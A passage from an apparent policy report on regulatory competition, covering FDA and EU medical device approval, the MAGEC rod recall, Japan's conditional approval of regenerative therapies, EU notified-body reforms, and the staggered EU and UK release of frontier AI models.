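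The FDA replied that it still required reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. It said it sent fewer warning letters because it now relied more on inspections, and that companies were fixing violations at the same rate as before.

Rising approvals can't settle this dispute. The FDA counted 24 novel device approvals in 2009 and 95 in 2017. In testimony to Congress, it credited user fees, changes in federal law and its own faster procedures. Its average decision time for one type of application, used mostly for novel devices of low or moderate risk, fell from 770 days in 2009 to 259 in 2014.

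Faster reviews raise the number of approvals only temporarily. Suppose companies submit 60 devices a year, each review takes two years, and the agency approves half of them. It then approves 30 devices a year and has 120 applications in progress. If it cuts the review to one year, it will have only 60 in progress. Clearing the other 60 produces 30 extra approvals once, and then the agency returns to 30 a year. A lasting rise requires more applications or a higher approval rate. The FDA would receive more applications if manufacturers came back from Europe, even if its standards stayed the same.

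A better test would compare the number of patients, the use of control groups and the length of trials for similar devices before and after 2012. The Associated Press did not do this, but it did describe some individual decisions, including one on Maestro, an implant that treats obesity by stimulating the nerves between the stomach and the brain. The FDA and the manufacturer had agreed that patients with the implant should lose at least 10% more of their excess weight than patients given a sham treatment. After a year the difference was 8.5%. The agency still approved Maestro in 2015, citing a survey it had paid $280,000 for, in which patients said they would accept the risks.

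The agency approved Maestro under the same legal standard but relaxed the test it had agreed for meeting that standard. One argument for this was that patients lost some weight and may have had few other options. But Christy Foreman, who led the agency's device review office for four years, told the Associated Press that after 2012 the staff had to work out "how to reduce the premarket data requirements". She was an industry consultant when she said this, so she had little commercial reason to criticise lighter requirements.

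The FDA also faced pressure at home. Manufacturers' fees covered about 35% of the device centre's budget in 2018, and Congress required the agency to ask for the "least burdensome" evidence, under laws that the agency and industry lobbyists had helped to draft. These pressures are hard to separate from competition with Europe, because manufacturers' main argument in Congress was that they were launching abroad.

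The FDA has repeatedly denied that it was competing. Its *2024 CDRH Innovation Report* describes "first in the world" as a measure of timely access. Shuren told a conference that he valued having important devices reach other countries at about the same time, as Craven (2024) reported in *MedCon*. The 2020 target fits that account because it counted parallel launches as successes. But the FDA also welcomed, in its innovation report, the fact that the American market had become more attractive for early launches. The head of the manufacturers' trade association AdvaMed said that Shuren had wanted to make the United States the primary market for medical technology and had succeeded. Shuren's successor, Michelle Tarver, repeated the "first in the world" aim in October 2024, according to MedTech Dive.

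### A spinal rod for children

The MAGEC rod straightens the spines of young children with severe scoliosis. Surgeons attach it to the spine, and doctors lengthen it as the child grows, using magnets outside the body. Traditional rods require repeated operations to lengthen them.

The Californian company Ellipse won European approval for its MAGEC rod in 2009 after experiments in pigs. A surgeon in Hong Kong then carried out the first human trials. The resulting study, which Ellipse funded, reported on two patients and concluded that the rod "improves quality of life". Behrooz Akbarnia, a surgeon who advised Ellipse, said the company had expected to need a large trial that included American children before it could sell the rod in the United States. In early 2014 the FDA told Ellipse that it could use the 510(k) route instead. Ellipse claimed substantial equivalence to a mechanical implant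 from the 1950s, and the FDA cleared the rod in 35 days.

The first American child to receive MAGEC rods got them in 2013 under a compassionate-use exemption. The rods began to break within a year, and surgeons removed them in 2016. In January 2018 Thomas Joyce, an engineer at Newcastle University, reported that all 34 rods his laboratory had examined showed metal wear. Joyce had been an expert witness for lawyers suing the makers of metal hip implants, but gave the fees to his university.

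Regulators acted two years later, after the rod's new owner, NuVasive, reported that end caps were coming off about 0.5% of the implants. The FDA classified the recall as Class II, its middle category, according to Fierce Biotech's *NuVasive pares down MAGEC family scoliosis implants amid FDA safety warning*. In March 2020 the British regulator, the MHRA, asked the company to stop supplying all versions of the rod. In April its alert *Spinal implant* (MHRA, 2020) told hospitals to stop implanting them and to trace every patient who had one. The notified body suspended the European certificate in March 2021, and NuVasive halted shipments worldwide that April.

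The same product then returned to each market at very different speeds. American sales resumed in July 2021, after about three months, but only for a modified version. The FDA judged that the benefits outweighed the known risks, although tests of how tissue reacts to the rod's inner parts were still under way, according to its *Potential Concerns with NuVasive MAGEC System Implants* (2021). The European certificate was reinstated after eight months. Britain waited until March 2024, four years after supplies stopped, and required a follow-up study of patients exposed to metal debris, according to the MHRA's *MAGEC X System, NuVasive Specialized Orthopedics (NSO)* (2024). British caution accounts for only part of that wait, because NuVasive took a year to reply in writing to the regulator's conditions, according to the MHRA's *MAGEC timeline*.

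The United States was stricter than Europe in at least one respect. In 2021 its rules allowed the rod to stay in a child for two years, while Europe allowed six. Europe adopted the two-year limit when it restored the certificate.

The FDA accepted less evidence for the MAGEC rod than its manufacturer had expected to provide, but this only weakly suggests that competition with Europe was the cause. The rod had already been on sale in Europe for five years, so the United States could no longer be first, and the 510(k) route had allowed implants onto the market without trials since the 1970s. A trial before 2014 might well have revealed the breakages and metal wear. It would not have caught the loose end caps, which affected a design that went on sale in 2018, according to *An Analysis of the Food and Drug Administration Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience Database*.

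### Japan changes its law

Regenerative medicine uses living cells to repair or replace damaged tissue. South Korea approved three stem cell products in 2011 and 2012, while Japan was spending heavily to lead the field. According to Sipp and Sleeboom-Faulkner, an industry group told a Japanese cabinet committee in November 2012 that South Korea had approved five times as many cell products as Japan since 2010. A government research institute had already complained of "tremendous regulatory disparities" between Japan and other economies.

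Japan amended its pharmaceutical law in 2013, and the new rules took effect in November 2014. Ordinarily, a company must prove that a treatment works in a large trial before selling it. Under the new rules, a company with a cell or gene therapy can win conditional, time-limited approval by showing that the therapy is safe and can reasonably be expected to work. National health insurance can pay for the therapy while the company collects data on the patients who receive it. Before the approval expires, the company must apply again and prove that the therapy works, or take it off the market.

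This is much stronger evidence of a standards effect than the American case. Policymakers saw a rival approving more products, treated this as a competitive problem and reduced the evidence that the law required before sale. But Sipp and Sleeboom-Faulkner also identify the influence of the Heartland Institute, an American free-market group that had published a proposal to let companies sell drugs while mid-stage trials were running. The head of a Japanese anti-tax group translated an early version and lobbied for it, and the proposal's author later thanked him for helping to turn the ideas into Japanese law.

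Japan also relaxed its rules, even though it could pass little of the harm to other countries. A CE marking allowed a device to be sold in some thirty countries, but Japanese conditional approval covers only Japan, so Japanese patients and insurers bore nearly all the harm from a therapy that failed. In the earlier model, the government's share of the harm, s, was close to 1, so the government must have expected either a large gain for its industry or little harm.

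India's drug regulator cited the Japanese model when it conditionally approved a stem cell product in 2015, and a British expert group warned in 2014 that Japan's law put the United Kingdom at a disadvantage. In the United States, supporters of a 2016 bill to allow similar early sales argued that Europe and Japan had moved ahead. Sipp and Sleeboom-Faulkner argue that each relaxation encourages the next. Their examples show that officials and lobbyists used Japan as an argument, but fewer show that requirements fell as a result. The American bill failed. Congress later created a special designation for regenerative therapies, but by August 2019 the FDA had still not approved a stem cell product.

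The number of foreign developers the scheme attracted is also uncertain. Sipp and Sleeboom-Faulkner mention many joint ventures that sought permission for trials in Japan, but the first three products to win conditional approval all came from Japanese companies.

### HeartSheet and Collategene

The first of these was Terumo's HeartSheet, which won conditional approval in September 2015. Technicians grew cells from a patient's thigh muscle into thin sheets, and surgeons placed these on the failing heart. The approval rested on a trial of seven patients with no control group. The heart's pumping function worsened in two patients and stayed the same in the other five, according to Hakariya, Ozaki and colleagues (2025), in *Japan's Conditional/Time‐Limited Early Approval System in Regenerative Medicine*. A course of treatment cost 14.76 million yen, about $99,000.

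Terumo had five years to compare 60 treated patients with 120 others. Halfway through, it had recruited fewer than ten, according to *Review Mechanisms for Advanced Medical Therapies in Japan and Thailand*, and the government gave it three more years. Patients paid part of the price, so they helped fund the company's research.

The final comparison covered 49 patients who received the sheets and 102 who did not. After adjustment for differences such as age, the treated patients died of heart-related causes at 1.9 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 4.4), according to the *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2024) from the PMDA, Japan's medicines and devices regulator. The interval includes no effect, so the result does not show that HeartSheet increased these deaths. But Terumo had planned the study assuming that 95% of treated patients would survive for two years,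 compared with 75% of the others. That would mean a death rate more than 80% lower, and even the favourable end of the interval is a reduction of only 20%.

Patients were not assigned to the two groups at random, and the treated group was about ten years younger on average. Before adjustment, 20% of the treated group had died from any cause, compared with 28% of the other group. The adjusted result therefore depends on how well the statistical model accounted for such differences. In July 2024, almost nine years after the conditional approval, a government council refused full approval and Terumo stopped selling the product.

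Collategene, a gene therapy for severely blocked leg arteries, left the market at about the same time. It had received conditional approval in 2019. The Pharma Letter's *BRIEF—Collategene sales rights deal terminated in Japan and the USA* (2024) reported that its developer, AnGes, withdrew the application for full approval in June 2024 and let the conditional approval expire. Hakariya and colleagues say AnGes withdrew it because the follow-up study failed to show that the therapy worked. Citeline's *AnGes To Withdraw, Refile HGF Gene Therapy In Japan* reported that AnGes planned to apply again later.

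The deadline worked in both cases, although slowly. PMDA officials maintained that it had not been inappropriate to presume in 2015 that HeartSheet worked. Hakariya and colleagues think the final refusal was scientifically fair but question whether HeartSheet deserved conditional approval. It was the only one of the first four products in the scheme whose original trial had reported no improvement in any patient.

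### The scheme since 2024

Japan kept the scheme after the council turned down HeartSheet. A week later, the government gave conditional approval to Akuugo, a cell therapy for brain injury, according to the PMDA's *Products Approved in FY 2024*. *Regulatory Convergence in Cell and Gene Therapy* reports that the government had issued its first detailed guidance on such approvals that March, including how companies should plan the later test of effectiveness.

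The council that advises the government on what health insurance should pay resisted more strongly. It called for a rethink of coverage in August 2024 and for stricter prices in October 2025, and a month later it backed halving the profit component in the price of conditionally approved therapies. New pricing rules followed in January 2026, starting with the gene therapy Elevidys, according to headlines listed alongside Pharma Japan's *Japan Panel Says No to Full Approval of HeartSheet*. Lower prices reduce what a company gains by selling a therapy before proving that it works, without delaying patients' access.

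In March 2026 Japan conditionally approved the world's first two products made from induced pluripotent stem cells (iPS cells), which are adult cells reprogrammed so that they can become other types of tissue. The Nation's *Japan OKs World's 1st iPS Cell-Based Products* reports that trials after launch will test whether the products work. One, Amchepry, replaces brain cells lost in Parkinson's disease. *Japan grants conditional, limited approval to a stem cell-based therapy for Parkinson's* (Jackon, 2026) reports that only patients treated within the Japanese health system can receive it. The other product is a patch of heart muscle cells from the Osaka researchers who had helped to develop HeartSheet. They had tested the patch in eight patients, one more than in the original HeartSheet trial.

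The scheme may also have had its first success. Stemirac, a stem cell treatment for spinal cord injury, won conditional approval in 2018 after 12 of 13 patients improved in a trial without a control group. On 15 October 2026, almost eight years after that approval, a government panel backed full approval, and the health minister said Stemirac would be the first product to move from conditional to full approval, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *脊髄損傷の再生医療製品「ステミラック注」、本承認を部会が了承 条件・期限付き承認から初*.

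## What limited certificate shopping in medicine, and what it cost

The EU could have stopped manufacturers from seeking out lenient notified bodies by sending every high-risk device to a single authority, as it does with many new medicines. When the European Commission raised this idea in a 2008 consultation, most respondents opposed giving the EU's medicines agency a larger role in devices. The EU kept the notified bodies and tried to make them stricter, more alike and less secretive.

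In February 2012, after the PIP scandal, the European Commission and national governments agreed on measures they could take without new legislation while officials drafted what became the MDR. According to the Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014), notified bodies differed significantly in how deeply they examined manufacturers' clinical evidence, as the bodies themselves acknowledged.

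### Joint assessments

Each country had supervised its own notified bodies, although most of the patients at risk lived elsewhere. From February 2013, assessors from other countries and the Commission joined the national authority in inspecting these bodies. These outside assessors had less reason to overlook faults because patients in their own countries would receive the devices.

The inspections were voluntary at first. By May 2014 the teams had assessed at least one body in 22 of the 23 countries that had any, and they found between 5 and 20 faults at each body. Some of the faults were major in about half the countries. Common problems were superficial reviews of manufacturers' clinical data and a lack of evidence that staff were qualified.

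In 2012, national authorities had separately reviewed the bodies that handled high-risk devices. Nearly all the countries confirmed their bodies' designations, though at least eight ordered corrections or limited what a body could certify. The joint teams covered a somewhat different set of bodies, so the results are not strictly comparable. But the joint teams found faults at every body they covered, which suggests that national supervisors had missed or tolerated many faults.

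In September 2013 the Commission made joint assessment compulsory before a country could designate a body or renew its designation. One of the first five compulsory assessments ended with the rejection of a new applicant.

*Notified bodies dropping like flies* (Maxwell, 2013) listed four bodies that had lost a designation and one under suspension. Two were in Turkey, and the others in Britain, Lithuania and Slovakia. The Slovak body, EVPU, had accepted the design of the fake hip, but the list shows it losing only its designation for powered implants such as pacemakers, and hips come under a different directive.

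These penalties also affected the bodies' customers. If a body lost its designation, its certificates became invalid, and manufacturers could sell only the batches they had already released. If an authority suspended a body, existing certificates stayed valid, but manufacturers could not change them and usually could not renew them. An easy certificate from a weak body had therefore become a commercial risk, even if the device never hurt anyone.

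The industry association MedTech Europe (2018) linked the fall in the number of notified bodies since 2012 to tighter controls and joint audits, but inspections were probably only part of the cause. By May 2014 the Commission knew of one body that had lost its designation completely after a voluntary joint assessment. Several others had closed in 2013 before any inspection was announced, perhaps because they expected to fail or could not afford the stricter requirements.

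It is also uncertain how much the surviving bodies improved. The European Commission concluded that the compulsory assessments up to January 2017 had helped countries interpret the requirements in the same way, but it was judging its own programme. A better test would compare the evidence behind similar devices certified before and after 2013, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

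By removing some weak notified bodies, the inspections also gave the others an argument for keeping the system in which manufacturers chose among them. The European Parliament was considering a proposal to involve the medicines agency in designating special bodies for the riskiest devices. Gert Bos, an executive at BSI and president of the notified bodies' association Team-NB, told Maxwell that the joint audits made such control unnecessary.

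### Unannounced audits

PIP's certifier always announced its visits, although the directives allowed surprise ones, and this made it easier for the company to hide the industrial gel. In September 2013 the Commission recommended that notified bodies visit factories at random without warning and test samples from production. It also recommended comparing the number of finished products with the quantity of key raw materials the manufacturer had bought, a check that would have exposed PIP's fraud.

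Notified bodies were slow to start unannounced audits. Of the 22 bodies that joint teams assessed between February 2013 and February 2014, only five had carried one out. Another 14 were allowed to under their contracts or terms but never had. A body that audits its clients without notice may lose them to one that doesn't, so each had a reason to wait for the others. Public pressure on all of them at once reduced this problem. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that bodies that skipped the visits risked losing their designation. In April 2014, most of the 42 bodies at a meeting in Brussels were testing the procedure or had already carried out real unannounced audits.

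The MDR later required at least one unannounced visit to each manufacturer every five years. There is little evidence of how well unannounced visits work. WiredGov's *Restoring confidence in medical devices* reported in June 2014 that there was no reliable information on how many had taken place or what effect they had. Unannounced visits are also a remedy for fraud, and would have done little about a badly designed implant such as the ASR hip.

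### Article 53 and the second application

Article 53 of the MDR still allows a manufacturer to apply to any notified body designated for its type of device, and still forbids it to have two bodies assess the same device in parallel. Under its new provisions, a manufacturer must tell the next body about any earlier refusal and declare whether it withdrew an application before a decision. When a manufacturer withdraws, the body must inform all the others. This closes the old loophole of withdrawing early to avoid a refusal.

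A simple calculation shows how much disclosure might help. Suppose that each body has a 10% chance of wrongly passing a certain dangerous implant, and that the manufacturer will try up to five bodies, one after another. If each body reviews the device independently and knows nothing of the earlier attempts, the chance that at least one passes it is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

Now suppose that a body that knows of an earlier failure looks harder and is wrong only 5% of the time. The chance becomes

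1 − 0.9 × 0.95⁴ = 27%

A company that could apply to only one authority would have a 10% chance. On these assumptions, disclosure removes a little under half of the extra risk from being able to try again elsewhere. It would help more if later reviewers became much stricter, and not at all if they ignored the warning.

Article 53 has been only partly in force for most of the time it has existed. Bodies were supposed to report withdrawn applications through EUDAMED, the EU's medical device database, but the MDR postponed this duty until the database was ready. From May 2021 to May 2026, the next body a manufacturer applied to therefore depended largely on the manufacturer to be honest about earlier applications. Manufacturers can also still sound out several bodies before applying to any of them. There seem to be no published figures on how many manufacturers have declared an earlier failure,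 or on what the next body then decided.

### A second opinion on a pacemaker

For some of the riskiest devices, the MDR adds a check that is the same whichever notified body the manufacturer chooses. For new Class III implants and some Class IIb devices that deliver or remove medicines, the notified body must send its assessment of the clinical evidence, with the manufacturer's own evaluation, to a panel of independent experts. The experts give an opinion only if they decide the device needs one, for example because it is highly novel or because serious incidents with similar devices have increased. The notified body must consider any opinion and justify departing from it, but it still makes the final decision.

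The European Commission's *Expert decision and opinion* of March 2024 covers Aveir DR, a successor to the leadless pacemaker Nanostim. Aveir DR uses two leadless pacemakers that sit in different chambers of the heart and communicate wirelessly. The expert panel received the file on 19 January, decided on 14 February that the device was novel enough to need an opinion, and delivered the opinion on 28 March.

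The expert panel found the notified body's assessment thorough and agreed that the evidence matched the proposed use. It also listed problems to watch after launch. In the main trial, which had 300 patients, a pacemaker came loose during the procedure in 1.7% of patients and afterwards in another 1.7%. Almost all of these cases involved the unit in the upper chamber, the part with no predecessor. After a year, 12% of patients had suffered a serious device-related complication, compared with 4% in the main study of Micra, a competing single-unit pacemaker. The panel accepted the notified body's explanation that the two studies defined complications differently and that two implants carry more risk than one, but asked for further monitoring.

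This was a much better basis for a decision than the small study behind Nanostim's approval. If Aveir DR had perforated hearts as often as Nanostim did in its later European study, a trial of 300 patients would have produced about 12 cases, enough to reveal the problem. How long the battery would last was less certain. The experts wrote that earlier concerns about battery life "seem to be removed" because the company had redesigned the battery, but results beyond 12 months were still unknown, and many of Nanostim's battery failures had appeared later than that.

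The order of launch had also changed. Nanostim went on sale in Europe and never won American approval, but the FDA approved Aveir DR in mid-2023, before the European panel had received the file.

The experts agreed with the notified body, so the case does not show that a panel would stop a device that a lenient body wanted to pass. Manufacturers once feared a much stronger review. Citeline's *EU Parliament Panel OKs Pre-Market Review Process Derided By Industry* quotes the head of the trade group Eucomed, who in 2013 called an earlier version of the extra review a "PMA in disguise". Unlike the FDA, which can refuse premarket approval (PMA), the European experts can only advise.

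### EUDAMED and the monthly calls

The first version of EUDAMED already existed when the PIP scandal broke, but the public could not see it. Data-protection rules kept even notified bodies from reading its reports of harm caused by devices they had certified. The MDR called for a new version that records devices, manufacturers and certificates, including those that notified bodies have refused or withdrawn, and makes much of this public. A surgeon could then look up which body had certified an implant, and a researcher could begin to count refusals.

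The new database came years late and, as Damkjær and colleagues noted, was still not fully working in June 2024. Four of its six parts, covering companies, devices, certificates and market surveillance, became compulsory on 28 May 2026, but notified bodies have until May 2027 to enter older certificates. The Commission left the parts for vigilance reports and clinical studies until later, so for now it is easier to find out from the database who approved a device than how patients fared with it.

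The long delay has limited research into whether any of these reforms worked. Damkjær and colleagues reviewed 139 studies of medical devices and found that only nine examined approval in the EU. Researchers mostly used American databases because those were public.

In July 2012, national authorities also began sharing warnings directly in monthly conference calls about suspicious devices. By April 2014 they had discussed 72 cases. An average of 23 countries joined each call, but five never took part, and four countries supplied three-quarters of the cases. The calls probably helped authorities that were already looking for problems, but could not force other authorities to do so.

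### How medicines narrowed the choice

National drug agencies once had similar reasons to compete for business. Under the mutual recognition procedure, which the EU introduced in its modern form in 1995, a company chooses one country's agency to assess its drug first. Other countries then have 90 days to accept that assessment. The chosen agency earns a larger fee and more prestige than the others.

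The sociologists John Abraham and Graham Lewis studied this system in Britain, Germany and Sweden. In *Regulating Medicines in Europe* (2000), they argued that agencies dependent on companies' fees competed for applications, chiefly by assessing drugs faster, and that this pressure could weaken patient protection. Their case is stronger on how agencies behaved than on whether patients were harmed, because an agency can also speed up by hiring more staff or organising its work better.

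Medicines law always gave strict countries more protection than device law did. A country that saw a potential serious risk to public health could object, and the drug stayed off its market during the dispute. In the early years, companies often avoided a ruling by withdrawing their application in the country that objected and selling the drug in the others. Under rules that took effect in 2005, the objection goes to a group of national agencies even if the company withdraws there. If the agencies can't agree within 60 days, a scientific committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) reviews the case, and the Commission issues a decision that binds every country involved. A lenient first assessment is now less useful to a company, because a single objection can reopen it everywhere.

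For many new drugs, the EU stopped letting companies choose which national agency would approve them. Biotechnology drugs have had to go through the EMA since it opened in 1995. Lawmakers extended the requirement in 2005 to drugs for rare diseases and to new substances for cancer, HIV, diabetes and neurodegenerative diseases, and in 2008 to new substances for autoimmune and viral diseases. The company files one application, a committee with members from every EU country gives its opinion, and the Commission approves or refuses the drug for the whole EU. National agencies still do most of the scientific work and receive part of the fee, so they still have a reason to want the work, but none of them can offer approval in return.

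Central authorisation has its own weaknesses. A mistake by the committee affects patients in every member state, and no stricter agency can keep the drug out for long. Central authorisation also doesn't stop a company from launching in the United States or Japan first. The EU has revised its medicines law, and the new rules enter into force on 23 December 2026, according to RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026).

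### Shared audits and common guidance

Regulators on different continents have also shared inspections. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), one inspection of a manufacturer's quality system can serve the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. The inspectors use a common checklist that includes each country's requirements, and they grade faults on a common scale. Each regulator then decides for itself what to do with the report. Canada has required these audits for most devices above its lowest risk class since 2019, while the FDA accepts them in place of its own routine inspections.

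The programme saves manufacturers from repeated inspections and makes the reports easier to compare. But private organisations carry out the audits, and the manufacturer still chooses and pays them. Regulators vet these organisations jointly, much as European countries now vet notified bodies. The audit covers how the company designs, makes and monitors its products. It does not replace the review of clinical evidence, so a good MDSAP report doesn't mean that a device works.

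The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), founded in 2011, writes common guidance on topics such as clinical evidence, software and the identification numbers printed on devices. Its members include the United States, the EU, Japan and China, and the guidance takes effect only where a member adopts it. If two regulators ask for the same study in the same format, a company saves less by going to one of them first. But a government that wants to attract launches can ignore the guidance or apply it loosely.

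Regulators also exchange evidence from patients. *US FDA Update* (Tarver, 2025), a presentation to the forum by the head of the FDA's device centre, reports that the agency had engaged with 100 national or regional registries from 45 countries. This could help the FDA notice a failing implant that went on sale elsewhere first, as Australia's registry did with the ASR hip.

### Which measures have the best evidence

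The table ranks these measures by the strength of the evidence that they limited companies' ability to shop for a lenient reviewer. Only central authorisation removed companies' choice of reviewer. Joint assessments removed some of the options, and most of the other measures gave reviewers or the public more information.

| Measure | Effect on the company's choice | Evidence that it limited shopping |
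|---|---|---|
| Central authorisation of medicines | Removes it within the EU | Strong, because the law leaves only one place to apply |
| Binding referrals for medicines | Makes a lenient first assessment less useful | Fairly strong, because one country's objection can reopen the case for all |
| Joint assessments | Closes or restricts some weak bodies | Good on faults and penalties, weak on later decisions |
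| Expert panels | Leaves it, but adds a common second review | Limited, because the pacemaker panel agreed with the notified body |
| Unannounced audits | Leaves it | Weak, because the early data cover only how often bodies used them |
| Article 53 | Leaves the first choice and exposes later ones | Weak, because the duty to notify other bodies waited until 2026 |
| EUDAMED | Leaves it, but makes it more visible | Too recent to judge |
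| MDSAP and IMDRF | Leaves it | Very weak, and neither was set up for this purpose |

This ranking reflects how well each measure limits shopping, which may or may not make products safer. Central authorisation ranks first because, by design, companies can't choose their reviewer and so can't seek out a lenient one. Joint assessments are the best-supported measure within the device system because there are findings about real reviewers.

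None of the European reforms included the random assignment or central fund used in the Gujarat experiment, so manufacturers still choose and pay their notified body. Registries and liability also improved safety in some cases, but they work mainly after patients receive a device.

### Queues and postponed deadlines

The MDR required every notified body to apply again for designation under stricter criteria, a process MedTech Europe expected to take 18 months on average. *Overview of NBs at each stage of the process* (2020) records that 44 of the 49 existing bodies outside Turkey had applied by December 2020, but authorities had designated only 18, including a British body about to lose its EU status because of Brexit. The MDR took effect less than six months later. By March 2025 there were 51 bodies for devices, diagnostic tests or both, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute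 (2025), which surveys them for the Commission.

Fewer bodies then had to do more work on each file. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the MDR and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates, according to the figures the Commission used to justify more time. About 17,000 certificates under the old directives were due to expire between January and May 2024, and the notified bodies expected to have issued only about 7,000 new certificates by then.

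Reviewers also disagreed about what the new law required. Damkjær and colleagues cite interviews in which a consultant, asked when clinical evidence is sufficient under the MDR, answered that "no one knows". An unclear standard lengthens the wait because a company may have to supply more data after each round of questions. Companies also still have a reason to shop around, since different bodies can interpret the same requirement differently.

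Queues probably reduced certificate shopping in one respect. A notified body with a waiting list can refuse a client or annoy it with a surprise visit, because another client will take its place. If the EU clears the backlog, notified bodies may start to compete for customers again, which would test the joint assessments harder than the shortage did.

The EU responded to the backlog by postponing its deadlines. It had already moved the start of the MDR from May 2020 to May 2021 because of the pandemic. According to Citeline's *European Parliament Calls For Risk-Related Extensions Under MDR And IVDR*, a committee of the European Parliament in late 2022 called a further deferral "inevitable" and wanted any delay to depend on a device's risk class. In 2023 lawmakers let many devices with old certificates stay on sale until December 2027 for high-risk devices and December 2028 for others. Manufacturers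 had to apply for a new certificate by May 2024 to qualify. *Medical devices*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, attributes the repeated extensions to the notified bodies' lack of capacity.

These extensions prevented shortages but postponed the safety benefits. In 2027, ten years after the EU adopted the MDR, a patient could still receive a high-risk implant that a notified body had assessed only under the old directive. Manufacturers could also lose the extra time if they significantly changed a device's design, so some had a reason to put off improvements.

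Some products disappeared from the market. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation* (2025) found that the new system had strengthened safety requirements and oversight but reduced the availability of devices. It judged compliance costs disproportionate, especially for small companies and makers of niche devices. MedTech Europe's *Revision proposal is first step towards fixing Europe’s complex Medical Devices* (2025) makes the same complaints, as one would expect from the manufacturers' association.

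It is hard to say how much patients lost. The Commission acknowledged that it lacked the data for a full comparison of costs and benefits. A count of withdrawn products would not measure the harm, because some withdrawals harm patients far more than others. A device used on a few hundred newborns a year may earn too little to pay for a new certificate, and withdrawing it could do serious harm if surgeons have no substitute. Withdrawing one of forty similar hip implants would do almost no harm, and might help patients if it was the worst of them.

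### First launches after the MDR

Industry surveys suggest that the stricter rules changed where companies launched first. About half of the 475 manufacturers that MedTech Europe surveyed in 2022 said they had made the EU a lower priority for the first approval of new devices, or would do so. The Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Los Angeles, surveyed device companies and reported a similar shift towards seeking American approval first. An FDA survey had already found a modest shift in the same direction by 2020.

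All three organisations had some interest in the result or close ties to the industry. MedTech Europe was campaigning for lighter rules, the consultants work for device companies, and the FDA wanted to attract launches. The surveys also measured priorities and plans, which researchers could check by comparing approval dates on both continents for devices from the 2020s, as Hwang and colleagues did for older ones. Still, the survey results are in the direction that the launch-order effect would predict.

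The selection effect may have changed direction too, at least for medium-risk devices. The MDR requires clinical data for far more products than the directives did in practice, while 510(k) clearance in the United States usually requires none. A company whose device resembles an older one but has had little clinical testing may now find the American route easier. Nobody appears to have studied this, and it would not apply to devices that need full premarket approval.

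The FDA itself now puts less emphasis on being first. In Tarver's presentation, the device centre's stated aim no longer includes the words "first in the world", though we can infer little from this about how the centre reviews devices.

### The proposal to simplify the MDR

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed to relax parts of the MDR. The proposal would set time limits for notified bodies' assessments, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). Another law firm, Crowell & Moring (2025), expects notified bodies to be less involved and requirements for clinical evidence to be lighter. Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* says the proposal would also end the fixed five-year renewal of certificates, lower the risk class of some devices and create faster routes for breakthrough products.

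These changes carry different risks. Ending renewals might reduce safety only slightly, because Kramer, Tan and colleagues knew of no device that Japan or China had removed through similar reviews. Common time limits would speed up access without changing what a manufacturer has to show, and would leave notified bodies less room to compete on speed. But an overworked reviewer could approve a doubtful file to meet the deadline. Lighter clinical requirements lower the standard most directly. Their effect depends on which devices they cover, since a new trial adds little for a scalpel but a great deal for a heart valve.

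The proposal is partial evidence that competition for launches affects standards. Companies said they were moving first launches away from Europe, and the Commission's evaluation listed damage to competitiveness among the reasons for changing the rules. But it also listed disproportionate costs and fewer available devices, which would justify some changes even without competition from other countries. The evidence from Japan was clearer because the industry there had pointed to a particular rival.

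The proposal's general direction has broad support. MedTech Europe (2026) backed it, including the open-ended certificates, but asked for changes. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body representing employers, unions and other groups, welcomed the proposal by 191 votes to none, with four abstentions, on condition that it fully safeguards patient safety.

The proposal is not yet law. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must first agree on the same text. The Parliament's health committee has adopted its position, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the full Parliament would vote in December.

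## Where frontier AI models are released first, and why

Before 2021, a manufacturer that launched an implant in Europe could often avoid a clinical trial that the FDA would have required. AI developers had no similar reason to prefer either Europe or the United States, because neither required safety approval before release. Release dates still differed, mostly because of privacy law, competition law and, from June 2026, American national security policy.

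### Models that reached Europe late

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, compared when Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released language models in the United States, the EU and the UK. The comparison covers 375 releases from June 2018 to May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK. These percentages correspond to about 42 and 26 releases, which add up to the 68 cases GovAI counted, so it seems to count a model twice if it was late in both places.

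Nearly nine in ten releases reached the EU on time. GovAI checked which model ranked highest at each point in time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, and found that the UK never had to wait for the top model. The EU waited once, for the Claude 3 Opus web app, which was 71 days late. For comparison, Europe's median lead in medical devices that needed a new premarket approval was 36 months.

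Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK, the highest overall rate of the four companies. The other three faced the same European laws, so part of the difference must come from Meta's products or how it interprets those laws.

Delays also became rarer over time. GovAI suggests that the developers turned from research groups into businesses, with compliance staff and more reason to sell everywhere. Regulators may also have clarified how data protection law applies to language models. In the first five months of 2026, no model that the four companies released to the general public came late to the EU or the UK.

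### How GovAI judged the causes

GovAI used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each gap between release dates. It attributed 56 of the 68 gaps mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that was not ready. The other three fit neither group.

GovAI rightly calls these attributions tentative. Public sources often depend on what the company chose to say, and a company short of computing power may prefer to blame a law it dislikes. But even if a third of the 56 attributions were wrong, regulation would still be the main cause of 37 cases, more than half of the total.

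The main obstacle was data protection law, especially its limits on training with personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for using information about identifiable people, and developers train models on text and images that contain a lot of this information. Models that handle images, audio or live video seem to have met more obstacles than text models, perhaps because faces and voices identify people easily.

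The UK kept broadly the same data protection law after leaving the EU, yet had fewer delays. GovAI attributes this to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to AI. If that is right, launch order depends on how regulators apply a law as well as on its text. Language may also explain some of the gap, because an English-only product is ready for Britain before most of Europe, but GovAI found too few such delays to account for much of it.

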